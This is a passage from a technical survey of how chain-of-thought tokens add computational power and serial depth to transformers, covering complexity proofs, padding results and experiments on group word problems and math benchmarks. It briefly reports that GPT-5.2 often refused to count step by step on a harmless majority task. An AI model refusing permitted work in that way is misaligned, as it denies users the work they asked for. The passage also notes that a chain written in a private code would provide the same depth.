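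Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, point out that such tiny gaps also make the construction unrealistic for softmax attention, which spreads its attention over all positions. To concentrate it on one position, the model's weights would have to grow as a power of the chain's length. Their own construction uses softmax and writes positions in binary, with one vector coordinate per bit, so that a wrong position always scores clearly lower than the right one. It still needs only about one token per step, and it works with the commonly used 16-bit numbers for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. However, the model's number of layers and width both grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

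Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, prove that a fixed-size transformer with softmax attention can also compute everything a Turing machine can, if it receives the relative positions of tokens. Their proof doesn't give Merrill and Sabharwal's match between tokens and steps. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the construction may need exponentially many tokens for *t* steps and a precision proportional to *t*.

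### Where the square comes from

For the upper bound, a Turing machine simulates the transformer. It stores the key vectors of all earlier positions on one tape and the value vectors on another. For each new token, it computes the query, then goes through the stored pairs one at a time, scoring each key and adding the matching value, multiplied by that score, to a running total.

Each of the *n* + *t* passes goes through up to *n* + *t* pairs, which gives about (*n* + *t*)² rounds. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 10,000, each attention head in each layer processes about 60 million pairs. The numbers have only logarithmically many bits, so each round takes few steps, and the total number of steps is *t*² + *n*² up to constant and logarithmic factors.

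The square therefore comes from computing attention sequentially. A transformer processes all these pairs in parallel within each pass, so they add to its total work but not to its serial depth. It is unknown whether a cleverer simulation could avoid most of the extra time. If it could, *t* tokens and *t* steps would be almost equally powerful.

The memory bound comes from a slower simulation that stores only the text between tokens. For each new token, the machine reruns the whole forward pass, which takes only logarithmic memory because a single pass is in TC0. It then adds the token to the text and erases the rest of its work. This memory bound and the lower bound of one step per token are both close to the best possible. Merrill and Sabharwal note that improving either by more than a logarithmic factor would settle long-standing questions about how time relates to memory.

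### One token per gate

Li and colleagues use circuits instead of Turing machines. They prove that a transformer that generates *T* reasoning tokens can evaluate any circuit with *T* gates, even if the transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits.

The position vectors encode the circuit, with each vector giving the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, the feed-forward network applies the gate, and the model writes the result as the next token. Later gates can use that token just like an original input.

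In the paper's example, the circuit has inputs 1 and 2, a NOT gate on input 1, and an AND gate on input 2 and the NOT gate's output. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1. The vector at position 2 encodes "NOT of position 1", so the transformer writes 1 at position 3. The vector at position 3 encodes "AND of positions 2 and 3", so the transformer next writes 1, the circuit's output.

This construction needs a different model for each input length, because each length has its own circuit. With polynomially many tokens, such families of models solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-size circuits, the class P/poly. This class contains all of P and, because it has no uniformity condition, some problems that no algorithm can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer has the same weights at every length, so with polynomially many tokens it can solve only problems in P.

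The circuit construction also proves, without relying on any conjecture, that a chain of thought makes fixed-precision transformers more powerful. Circuits with a number of gates proportional to *n* can compute parity, so these transformers can compute it with a chain of linear length, but not in a single pass.

Li and colleagues get an exact result for much longer vectors, whose length is polynomial in *n*. At logarithmic precision, generating *T* tokens is then equivalent to evaluating a circuit of *T* + 1 gates, each of which is itself a TC0 circuit. Each token therefore adds one more round of constant-depth parallel computation. The longer vectors let the model solve strictly more problems at any fixed chain length, such as *n*², but make no difference if the chain can be any polynomial length.

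### Arithmetic and tables of subproblems

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers more familiar tasks, including modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed value, like hours on a clock. With chain of thought, a transformer can solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably can't solve in one pass.

They also show that a chain can carry out *dynamic programming*, a general method that breaks a problem into overlapping subproblems and solves each once. They formalize the method as a set of subproblems, a function that computes each solution from earlier ones, and a function that combines the solutions into the final answer.

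Suppose we want to pay 6 units with as few coins as possible, using coins of 1, 3 and 4. The subproblems are the amounts from 0 to 6. The fewest coins for an amount n is one more than the smallest of the solutions for n − 1, n − 3 and n − 4. Solving the amounts in order gives the chain 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, and the last number is the answer (two coins of 3). Taking the largest coin first would use three coins (4 + 1 + 1). The order matters because each solution has to be in the text before another one can use it.

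### Longer chains solve more problems

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem leaves open whether slightly longer chains are always more powerful. It allows *n*² tokens to solve no more problems than *n* tokens, since *n* tokens might already be worth *n*² steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, rule this out. They prove that

CoT(*r*(*n*)) ⊊ CoT(*r*(*n*)^(1+ε))

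for every ε > 0 and every reasonable function *r* with *r*(*n*) ≥ *n*. The symbol ⊊ means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left and something more. For example, some problem is solvable with *n*^1.01 tokens but not with any constant multiple of *n*.

An analogous theorem for Turing machines has been known since the 1960s. Its proof builds a machine that runs every faster machine on a suitable input and gives the opposite answer. Le and colleagues say this method is hard to apply to transformers because it is unclear what it would mean for one transformer to take another as input and run it.

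They begin with a much weaker result that follows from the known simulations. These give

CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*³) ⊆ CoT(*t*³) ⊆ TIME(*t*⁹) ⊆ CoT(*t*⁹),

where *t*³ is a generous version of the upper bound *t*² with its logarithmic factors. Turing machines can solve strictly more in *t*⁹ steps than in *t*³, so *t*⁹ tokens must be more powerful than *t* tokens. This separates *n* from *n*⁹ but not from *n*².

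Padding, a standard technique in complexity theory, closes the gap. Suppose that every problem solvable with *n*² tokens were also solvable with *n* tokens, and take any problem that is solvable with *n*³ tokens. To each input of length *m*, add *m*^1.5 stars that carry no information. An input of 100 symbols gets 1,000 stars, so its new length is 1,100. The original problem may need a million tokens for this input, which is less than the square of the new length, 1.21 million. By the supposition, some transformer therefore solves the lengthened problem with a number of tokens proportional to the new length.

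A new transformer can solve the original problem by taking the input without stars, writing the 1,000 stars itself at the start of its chain, and then continuing as the other transformer would. The chain's total length is proportional to *m*^1.5, which is below *m*² for large *m*. So *n*² tokens are enough for a problem that seemed to need *n*³, and by the supposition *n* tokens are also enough. Repeating the argument extends this from *n*³ to *n*⁵ and then to *n*⁹, which contradicts the weaker result.

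Most of the paper is about making padding work inside a transformer. Attention covers the padding tokens, written as stars, as well as the real input. Extra layers therefore have to block out the stars, check that their number is right, and copy the vector at the last real input token to the last star. The new transformer also has to write exactly the right number of stars before it begins the actual computation.

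The proof fails for chains shorter than the input because the stars count as tokens. To show that *n* tokens are more powerful than √*n*, the proof would again need *m*^1.5 stars, but the whole chain can have only about *m* tokens. Le and colleagues leave this case open, though they expect longer chains to be more powerful there too. Their proof also doesn't identify a natural task that needs the longer chain.

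### Sequential time and serial depth

All of these theorems match tokens with the steps of a sequential machine or the gates of a circuit, both of which measure total work. In Li and colleagues' construction, a circuit of 1,000 gates takes 1,000 tokens whether the gates form a single line of depth 1,000 or ten layers of 100 gates each.

In dynamic programming, a chain of thought's token count can far exceed its token dependency depth. The usual method for finding the fewest edits that turn one 1,000-character text into another fills in a table of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, each of which depends on the cells above, to the left, and diagonally above-left. A chain with one token per cell has a million tokens, but the longest path of dependent cells has 1,999, because each step moves down, right or both. The token dependency depth is about 500 times smaller than the token count, and a different method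 might need even less depth.

The hierarchy theorem also depends on the total number of operations. Turing machines can solve more problems with more steps, and a transformer of fixed size performs more operations when it writes more tokens. By the same reasoning, a transformer of fixed size without a chain of thought does only about *n*² operations on an input of length *n*, so it can't solve every problem in P, even if TC0 and P turn out to be equal.

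The argument that chains of thought add serial depth rests on problems believed to lie outside TC0. If a transformer with a chain of thought solves such a problem at every input length, the chain must supply depth that a single pass lacks. The theorems don't establish how much depth a given number of tokens supplies, or how short a chain can be for a particular task.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

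The lower bounds show that suitable weights exist. In each proof, a person who already knows the algorithm sets the weights by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their lower bounds don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well. The upper bounds apply to trained transformers too, since they hold for all weights.

Unlike the constructions in these proofs, a trained model also makes mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and doesn't correct its errors, it completes 1,000 dependent steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

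Brösamle and Eckstein test whether their theory predicts what small transformers can learn. They train models to imitate a search procedure that solves Sudoku puzzles by filling in cells by trial and error and backing up when it gets stuck. Some models write one continuous chain, while others periodically write a summary and continue from it alone. In theory, a chain with summaries needs a context only as long as the memory of the machine it imitates, though the total number of tokens is still proportional to the number of steps the machine takes.

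The small models with summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with one continuous chain failed past a certain context length. Making the model larger, as Brösamle and Eckstein's theory suggests, clearly improved performance on longer contexts. Merrill and Sabharwal's theory, in which precision grows with the length of the chain, suggests using more bits per number, but going from 16 to 32 bits had almost no effect.

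The match between theory and training doesn't extend to every task. Brösamle and Eckstein also prove that a transformer can recognize any regular language in a single pass if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. They acknowledge that this result overestimates what training achieves, because transformers are hard to train on such tasks.

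## How many tokens buy how much serial depth

The model's parameter count *N*, its layer count *L*, and the number of tokens *T* in the chain are enough to estimate how much computation and serial depth the chain can contain.

### Counting operations and layers

For each token, a model multiplies almost every parameter by a value and adds the result to a sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*NT* operations to write *T* tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those models *N* counts only the parameters used.

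Attention adds to this because it compares vectors at different positions. For every earlier position, a layer with vectors of length *d* needs about 4*d* operations, half for the score and half for adding in the value. After a prompt of *n* tokens, the whole chain takes about 4*Ld*(*nT* + *T*²/2) of these operations. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that the number of operations therefore grows faster than the chain's length.

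Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and writes 10,000 tokens after a prompt of 1,000. The parameters account for 160 trillion operations and attention for about 31 trillion. With a short prompt, attention's total would exceed the parameters' total after about 61,000 tokens.

The longest possible path, counting the pass that produces the answer, is (*T* + 1)*L* layers, or 320,032 in this example. Reaching it requires every token to depend on the one before. If the token dependency depth is only *D*, the limit falls to (*D* + 1)*L*. The true depth may be lower still, since a token that copies a word from the prompt probably needs only a few layers.

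A layer is also much deeper than one operation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) calculates that one type of attention block in Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, is at most 73 operations deep, where an operation can combine two 32-bit values in any way. Counting layers is fine for comparing two chains from the same model, but it can mislead when comparing different architectures.

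### One product, 127 tokens

Suppose the model has to multiply 128 elements of the group A5, and it writes one token per product. If it works from left to right, it multiplies the first two elements, multiplies the result by the third, and so on for 127 products. If it works in a tree, it multiplies 64 neighboring pairs, then 32 pairs of results, and so on, which also takes 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 127 products. It could instead write 127 dots and then answer.

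| What the model writes | Tokens | Token dependency depth | Longest path with 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products from left to right | 127 | 127 | 4,096 layers |
| Products in a tree | 127 | 7 | 256 layers |
| Filler tokens | 127 | 0 | 32 layers |

The total work is the same in every row. The 8-billion-parameter model does about 2 trillion operations with its parameters whether it writes products or dots, and the amount of attention computation is also the same. Someone who knows only the token count or the total computation can't tell these chains apart.

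The two lists of products also take about the same time to write, because an ordinary model writes one token at a time, even though the first 64 products in the tree could all be computed at once. Filler tokens can be faster because, when they are known in advance, software can add them to the prompt and process them in parallel.

The A5 problem itself requires some growth in depth, but perhaps not much. He and colleagues prove that no constant-depth circuit can write a chain that raises a model's accuracy on a task above the best that such circuits can reach. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the tokens of a chain that solves the A5 problem must therefore build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. The tree meets this requirement with 7 rounds for 128 elements and 10 for 1,024, so the theorem doesn't require a model to work from left to right.

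### Padding adds width

A filler token is the same whatever the question is, so its vector starts with no information about the question. Attention can bring in that information, but no result gets back to the first layer, because the next token is just another filler. The longest path therefore stays at *L* layers, no matter how many fillers there are.

Filler tokens do add positions, however. Each position has its own vector and its own attention in every layer, so it can hold a separate intermediate result. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) works out how much expressive power this adds.

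Suppose a model uses this construction to check whether any two numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero. It gets 10,000 padding tokens, one for each ordered pair of positions. In one layer, each padding token retrieves its two numbers and tests whether they add up to zero. In the next, an attention head checks whether any of the tests succeeded. In general, for an input of length *n* and a logical formula that refers to *k* positions at once, the construction uses *n*^*k* padding tokens. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula nests its conditions, not on *n*.

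Formulas of this type that can also use the quantifier "for most pairs" describe exactly the problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomial padding solve exactly those problems. Earlier work had shown that padding doesn't let such transformers solve problems outside TC0, but not that it lets them solve every problem in TC0. The padding can be impractically long, since a formula with three positions needs a billion padding tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens.

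London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reach a similar result by simulating circuits directly. They call the fillers pause tokens and assign one to every gate and one to every wire. Two transformer layers simulate each circuit layer. The first copies the gates' values to the wires, and the second adds up the values on the wires that lead into each new gate. With polynomially many pause tokens, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if its precision is fixed, and exactly those in TC0 if its precision grows as log *n*.

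London and Kanade also prove that pause tokens let fixed-precision transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't. Without the extra tokens, a circuit whose size is some fixed power of *n* can simulate the transformer, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. This version of the proof allows different weights for each input length. They can't prove a strict gain at logarithmic precision, because nobody has strong enough lower bounds for threshold circuits.

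Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, prove that padded transformers have the same match with AC0 and TC0 whether they use softmax or hard attention and narrow or wide vectors, if each position can hold at least about log *n* bits. Only the precision and the number of layers make a difference. The paper also explains that unpadded transformers are hard to match with a circuit class because attention over *n* positions makes about *n*² comparisons per layer, which leaves no obvious way to do *n*³ operations in parallel.

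Padding can't replace layers, and at fixed precision London and Kanade prove this without relying on any conjecture. They show that for any number of layers, models with some larger number of layers can solve more problems, even when both get any polynomial amount of padding. The proof uses a 1980s theorem that AC0 circuits of a given depth can't solve everything that slightly deeper ones can.

### A test of padding on parity

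London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers to compute parity on strings of 20 to 300 bits. A threshold circuit can do this in two steps. It first tests in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. For a five-bit string with three 1s, the results are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The second step alternately adds and subtracts them, giving 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

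Each of these tests needs to cover the whole string. In a model with a causal mask, only the last position can attend to all the bits, so the model has little capacity to run *n* separate tests. Pause tokens placed after the string can all attend to the whole input, and each can run one test.

Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits. Removing the causal mask kept accuracy nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and adding *n* pause tokens with the mask in place worked even better. But no version did better than chance when trained on the final answer alone, so London and Kanade had to add "hints", which were labels for intermediate results.

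The comparison is less clean because the models learned from different hints. Those with pause tokens got the results of the threshold tests, while the masked model without them got the parity of each prefix of the string. Computing each of those parities is itself a parity problem, so these hints may have been less useful to a shallow network. The experiment shows that two layers can learn to use extra width when the training data spell out a parallel method, but not that they would find one by themselves.

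### Shortest chains for particular problems

Counting computation steps gives one lower bound on the length of the chain a problem needs. If every algorithm for the problem takes at least *t* steps and a forward pass takes about *n*², the chain needs at least *t*/*n*² tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues note that this bound is of little use for problems in P, because hardly anyone has proved that a specific problem in P needs more than about *n* steps.

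*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gets stronger bounds by restricting each attention head to reading the single position with the highest score. The model is otherwise permissive. The vectors can be wide, the feed-forward networks can compute anything, and each input length can have its own weights. Only the numbers of layers and heads have to stay fixed.

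They prove that a chain for parity then needs a number of tokens proportional to *n*. An adversary can fix some of the input bits so that each head attends to the same position whatever the other bits are. Each token of the chain then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, the adversary can fix those bits too and still leave most of the input free. The chain and the answer then stay the same however the free bits are set, but flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

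The same method gives bounds for several other problems:

- To find the middle digit of the product of two *n*-digit binary numbers, the chain needs order *n* tokens. A chain based on the Fourier transform can write the whole product in about *n* log *n*, compared with *n*² for the method taught in school.
- To find the median of *n* numbers, it needs order *n* tokens, and listing the lower half of the numbers in order is enough.
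- To decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links without loops, it needs order *E* log *V* tokens for *E* links and *V* points. The input names each link with two numbers of log *V* digits, so this is again proportional to the length of the input. Breadth-first search, which explores outward from the starting point, achieves it.

Small trained transformers followed the pattern. On parity with up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues kept only every *k*th step of the chain, and the models succeeded for *k* up to about 3. On the median task, dropping every second step made some models fail. On networks of 5 to 35 points, models without a chain did no better than chance on all but the smallest, while models with the full search in their chain got every answer right.

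### Few tokens and little depth are different things

Parity needs on the order of *n* tokens in Amiri and colleagues' model, even though it lies in TC0. A head in this model reads one position at a time and can't count, so the chain has to gather the *n* bits a few at a time. It could gather them in a tree, with a token dependency depth of only 7 for 128 bits. The bound for networks is similar, since its proof uses a family of networks whose paths TC0 circuits can find.

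In practice, chain of thought helps with parity even though depth isn't the obstacle. Amiri and colleagues cite work by Hahn and Rofin, who found that transformers are hard to train on functions whose answer changes whenever any single input bit changes. Computing such functions in one pass requires very precise weights, and chain of thought removes that difficulty. So an improvement from chain of thought is not in itself evidence that a problem needs serial depth.

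Tomlinson and colleagues restrict communication instead. In their model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), wherever the text is split, the computation on the second part can use only a few bits summarizing the first part, computed without access to the second, and a few tokens it selects from the first. The limits on the number of bits and tokens stay fixed as the input grows.

Parity is easy under these rules, because the second part needs only one bit, which records whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Although a majority gate solves majority in a single step, a chain needs order *n* tokens, because the count so far doesn't fit into a fixed number of bits.

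Deciding whether any two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of some fixed number also takes at least order *n* tokens. Finding paths in a network takes at least order *E* tokens. These lower bounds hold whenever the summary and the set of chosen tokens have constant size, however large the constants.

For upper bounds, Tomlinson and colleagues needed a stricter version of the model. In the original version, a chain could solve any problem, even one that no computer can solve, by copying out the input once. One side of the cut would then always have a complete copy, and the model doesn't limit what each side can compute. The stricter version requires that a computation of the same restricted type produce the summary.

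| Problem | Tokens in Amiri and colleagues | Tokens in Tomlinson and colleagues | Depth with wide gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Order *n* | No chain needed | Constant |
| Majority | No result | Between *n* and *n* log *n* | One gate |
| Median | Order *n* | No result | Constant |
| Path in a network | Order *E* log *V*, without loops | Between *E* and *V*² | Order log *V* is enough |
| Following *k* pointers | No result | At most *k* | Order log *k* is enough |

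In the last problem, a table gives a next position for every position, and the task is to start at position 1 and take *k* steps. The chain can write one position per step, however long the table is. A parallel machine can shorten this seemingly serial task by first working out where two steps lead from every position, then four, then eight. For 128 steps in a table of 1,000 entries, this reduces the depth from 128 rounds to 7 but increases the work from 128 lookups to about 7,000.

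Tomlinson and colleagues then gave three of the problems (majority, the matching numbers and paths) to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 500 examples at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning off or at the minimum, accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at every effort level, and its token count grew roughly linearly with problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and the matching task at size 101, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. Both models used far fewer tokens on problems that are easy in the BAPO model, such as finding the largest number in a list.

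Linear growth fits the lower bounds, but it would also appear if models went through the input item by item without needing to. Limiting the chain's length is a better test. Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning and asked it to reason in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. The shorter limits recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A limit of 200 words, less than the model normally used, was enough for near-perfect scores on paths and the matching task at size 101. The test didn't work for majority because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total.

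### Layers in place of tokens

A model can also get more depth from more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can recognize any regular language on inputs of length *n* in a single pass if it has

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The method is the tree again, at four layers per round. For 128 elements of A5 this gives 33 layers, one more than the 32 in the example above. A model with 32 layers can handle 64 elements and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000, but those figures leave out the rounding.)

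A similar result holds for paths in a network of *n* points, using 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers. The model first finds which pairs of points are connected by a path of at most two links, then at most four, then at most eight, and so on. To extend the paths, it checks every possible midpoint for every pair of points, which takes *n*³ padding tokens. The construction also needs some attention heads without a causal mask.

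For 128 points, that comes to 32 layers and about 2.1 million padding tokens. A chain that searches the network step by step needs on the order of *n*² tokens, or about 16,000. The single pass is far shallower but processes over a hundred times as many tokens.

Adding log *n* layers is also more powerful than adding log *n* tokens, since a chain that short leaves a transformer in TC0. Each token makes another *L* layers available, but only a small amount of information passes through it. Multiplying 1,024 elements of A5 in a tree produces 512 products in the first round, which take about 3,000 bits to write down. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most about 170 bits. Extra layers avoid this limit because each position passes its own vector up to the next layer.

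A model can combine computation within a pass with a chain of thought. If one pass can multiply 64 elements, the model can split 1,024 elements into 16 blocks, write one token for the product of each block, and multiply those 16 products in the final pass. This chain has 16 tokens, compared with 1,023 for the running product. None of the 16 depends on another, so the longest path goes through only two passes, or 64 layers. The number of tokens a problem takes therefore depends heavily on how much the model can do in each pass.

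Merrill and Sabharwal tested how many layers training actually needs. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of A5 elements, with the correct running product as the label at every position. For each size of model, they recorded the longest stretch it could track with at least 95% accuracy, using the best of several training runs. With a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results fit

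layers = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8.

Doubling the length took about five more layers, close to the four in the theorem. At 128 elements the formula gives about 18 layers, well below the 33 in the construction, so the trained models learned a shallower solution at these lengths.

Width was a poor substitute for depth. At six layers, each doubling of the width let the model track only about seven more elements, and the widest model, at 1,024, could track about 30. If the trend continued, tracking 128 elements with six layers would take a width of about 12 million. This extrapolates far beyond the four widths tested, but it agrees with the theory that width has to grow much faster than depth.

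These models were trained with the correct product at every position, which ordinary text does not give a language model. The results show what a model with a given number of layers can learn under favorable conditions, and a language model with as many layers may track only much shorter sequences.

Logarithmic depth also doesn't help with every problem. Merrill and Sabharwal note that P-complete problems such as Horn satisfiability probably still couldn't be solved. Multiplying 128 group elements takes 7 rounds because the multiplications can be arranged in a tree, but no such tree is known for iterated squaring, so 128 squarings take 128 rounds as far as anyone knows.

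## Experiments that erase, replace or shorten the chain

If chains of thought supply serial depth, they should help most on problems that need many dependent steps. Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks. Theorists believe three of them are serial: composing permutations of five objects, iterated squaring, and evaluating a Boolean circuit. The fourth, adding numbers modulo 7, was a control, because a single pass can do it by counting.

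All the models had vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads, and only the number of layers varied. Each trained for a million steps, with 64 newly generated examples per step, so memorizing examples helped little.

Li and colleagues trained three versions of each model. The "base" version learned only from final answers. The "cot" version learned to write a hand-designed chain, such as the running product after each permutation. The chain also gives the model many more labels to learn from, which could help even if depth made no difference. To control for this, the "hint" version learned from the same running products but had to produce all of them in a single pass, each at the position of an input token.

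On the permutation task, accuracy without a chain was mostly around 20%, which is chance because each entry in the answer is a number from 1 to 5. Only the models with a chain did well. With a chain, a single layer was enough for iterated squaring. Models with a chain were more accurate than models with hints on all three serial tasks, and the gap was largest for models with few layers. The test was also stricter for the chain models, which had to get every token of the chain right, not just the answer.

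In the control task, shallow models with hints could add numbers modulo 7 at moderate lengths, as expected, but models with a chain did much better on long inputs. As with parity, the chain helped even though the problem doesn't need serial depth.

### The ceiling of a task

Li and colleagues compared models trained with a chain to models trained without one. In *Ceiling of a Task*, a preprint from September 2026, He and colleagues instead removed a trained model's chain just before it answered.

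The *ceiling* of a task is the best accuracy, averaged over random inputs, that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. The average matters because the theorems about single passes guarantee only that a transformer gets some input wrong, and a model that fails on one input in a billion would still score almost 100% in an experiment.

The word problems of four groups have known ceilings:

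| Group | Random guess | Ceiling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | No part of the answer is available without serial work |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | Counting the odd permutations rules out half the answers |
| Z60, the numbers modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | Order doesn't matter, so counting is enough |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | The group is solvable |

The ceilings for A5 and S5 hold for long enough lists, assuming a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

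The A5 result goes back to a 2013 theorem by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, and its proof relies on disguising one list as another. To disguise the list g₁, g₂, g₃, pick random elements h₀, h₁, h₂ and h₃ and replace the list with

h₀⁻¹g₁h₁, h₁⁻¹g₂h₂, h₂⁻¹g₃h₃.

When the elements of the disguised list are multiplied, each h₁ and h₂ cancels against its inverse, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂g₃)h₃. Anyone who knows h₀ and h₃ can recover the original product, even though the disguised list is completely random. If a constant-depth circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random lists, many copies of it could run in parallel on different disguises of the same list. Combining their outputs would give the right product for every list, which would put the A5 word problem in TC0.

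He and colleagues prove three theorems about what a model can do with and without its chain. The theorems hold for any weights, regardless of how the model was trained.

If an experimenter replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots, random tokens or a repeat of the question, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for constant-depth computation. The model may have spent thousands of passes on the original chain, but that work doesn't affect the answer, which depends only on the replacement text and one more forward pass. A constant-depth circuit can write the replacement text, and adding one forward pass keeps the total depth constant.

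*Depth.* No constant-depth computation can closely imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling. By the necessity theorem, replacing the real chains with such imitations brings accuracy down to the ceiling or below. The replacement can lower accuracy by at most the distance between the real and imitated chains, measured from 0 to 1, so this distance must be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that gets 90% of long A5 products right, the distance is at least about 0.88.

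Once the chain ends, a constant-depth circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain as accurately as the model does, because the model's own final pass is such a circuit. Any serial work beyond what that pass can do must have happened while the model was writing the chain.

None of the theorems requires the chain to be readable or to describe the model's reasoning accurately. A chain in a private code would provide just as much serial depth, as long as its tokens carried the intermediate results.

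### Small models with and without their chains

He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers to multiply lists of group elements. Models that learned to write the running product after each element scored 1.000 on A5 at every length up to 128. When filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the finished chain, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing.

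Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer led to the same result. The researchers used three algorithms to further train four-layer models that had partly learned the task. On lists of 32 elements, these models scored 0.71 to 0.80 with their chains and at most 0.019 without them.

These scores match the ceiling, but the same models also fell to chance on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 1. They had been trained only to answer from a finished chain. The necessity theorem requires the drop on A5, but the drop would probably have happened even if the theorem were false.

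Models that never learned to use a chain are a better test of the limit. He and colleagues trained such models with the correct running product as a label at every position, like Li and colleagues' hints, and measured how far into a list each model stayed at least 90% accurate. Two-layer models tracked about 8 elements, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. For two and four layers, this number stayed about the same as the lists got longer, as expected if depth sets the limit.

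The exact numbers depend on more than depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for models of the same width, which uses a 95% threshold, gives only about 31 elements for eight layers.

He and colleagues also shortened the chain by training four-layer models to write only every second running product, every fourth, and so on. Models that wrote one step per element reached an accuracy of 1.000, and models with any shorter chain performed at chance.

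The depth theorem doesn't explain this failure. When the chain keeps every second product, each step only has to multiply the previous product by two more elements. Four-layer models with labels at every position could multiply about 30 elements in one pass, so weights that handle two per step very probably exist. He and colleagues conjecture only that an A5 chain needs on the order of *n*/log *n* tokens, which would allow chains shorter than *n*. On parity, an easier task, Amiri and colleagues' models handled a chain that kept only every third step.

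### Erasing the chains of reasoning models

To test full-size models, He and colleagues put the A5 problem into words. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object, such as "Upright-North", and listed the rotations to apply. It also included a table for each rotation, showing the resulting orientation for every starting one, so the model only had to look up one result after another. They gave 200 problems at each length to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

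With its full chain, Qwen3-32B found the final orientation for 62% of lists with 4 rotations and 29% of lists with 8. No model scored above 3% on lists of any length when filler replaced the chain or when there was no chain. Chains cut off at a fixed number of tokens helped only when that number was 512 or more.

Accuracy with the full chain fell to 4% at 16 rotations. He and colleagues take the decline as support for the depth theorem, because the chains were limited to 2,048 tokens while the problem kept growing. But that limit still allows 128 tokens per rotation at 16 rotations. Accuracy also fell at least as steeply on Z60, which needs no serial depth, from 60% at 4 rotations to 14% at 8 and 1% at 16. The models more likely made mistakes along the way or ran out of tokens.

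The researchers then used mathematics problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition. They tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. After each model wrote its chain, the researchers replaced or edited it and made the model state its answer immediately.

Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60, to between 0.13 and 0.33. Accuracy remained highest for the largest model. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on AIME 2024 and 0.69 on AIME 2025. These benchmarks have no known ceiling, and the idea of a ceiling hardly applies to a fixed set of short problems, since a lookup table could hold all the answers.

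Keeping only the first part of the chain gave intermediate results. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, they were:

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Chains that already contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

The model's accuracy was about equal to the share of cases in which the answer had already appeared. The model could seldom complete the missing part of the reasoning in its final pass.

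Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045. This doesn't show that the order of the reasoning is unimportant, because the model had already written the chain in its original order. By then, some sentence states the result, such as "So the total is 204", and the model can find that sentence in a single pass wherever it is.

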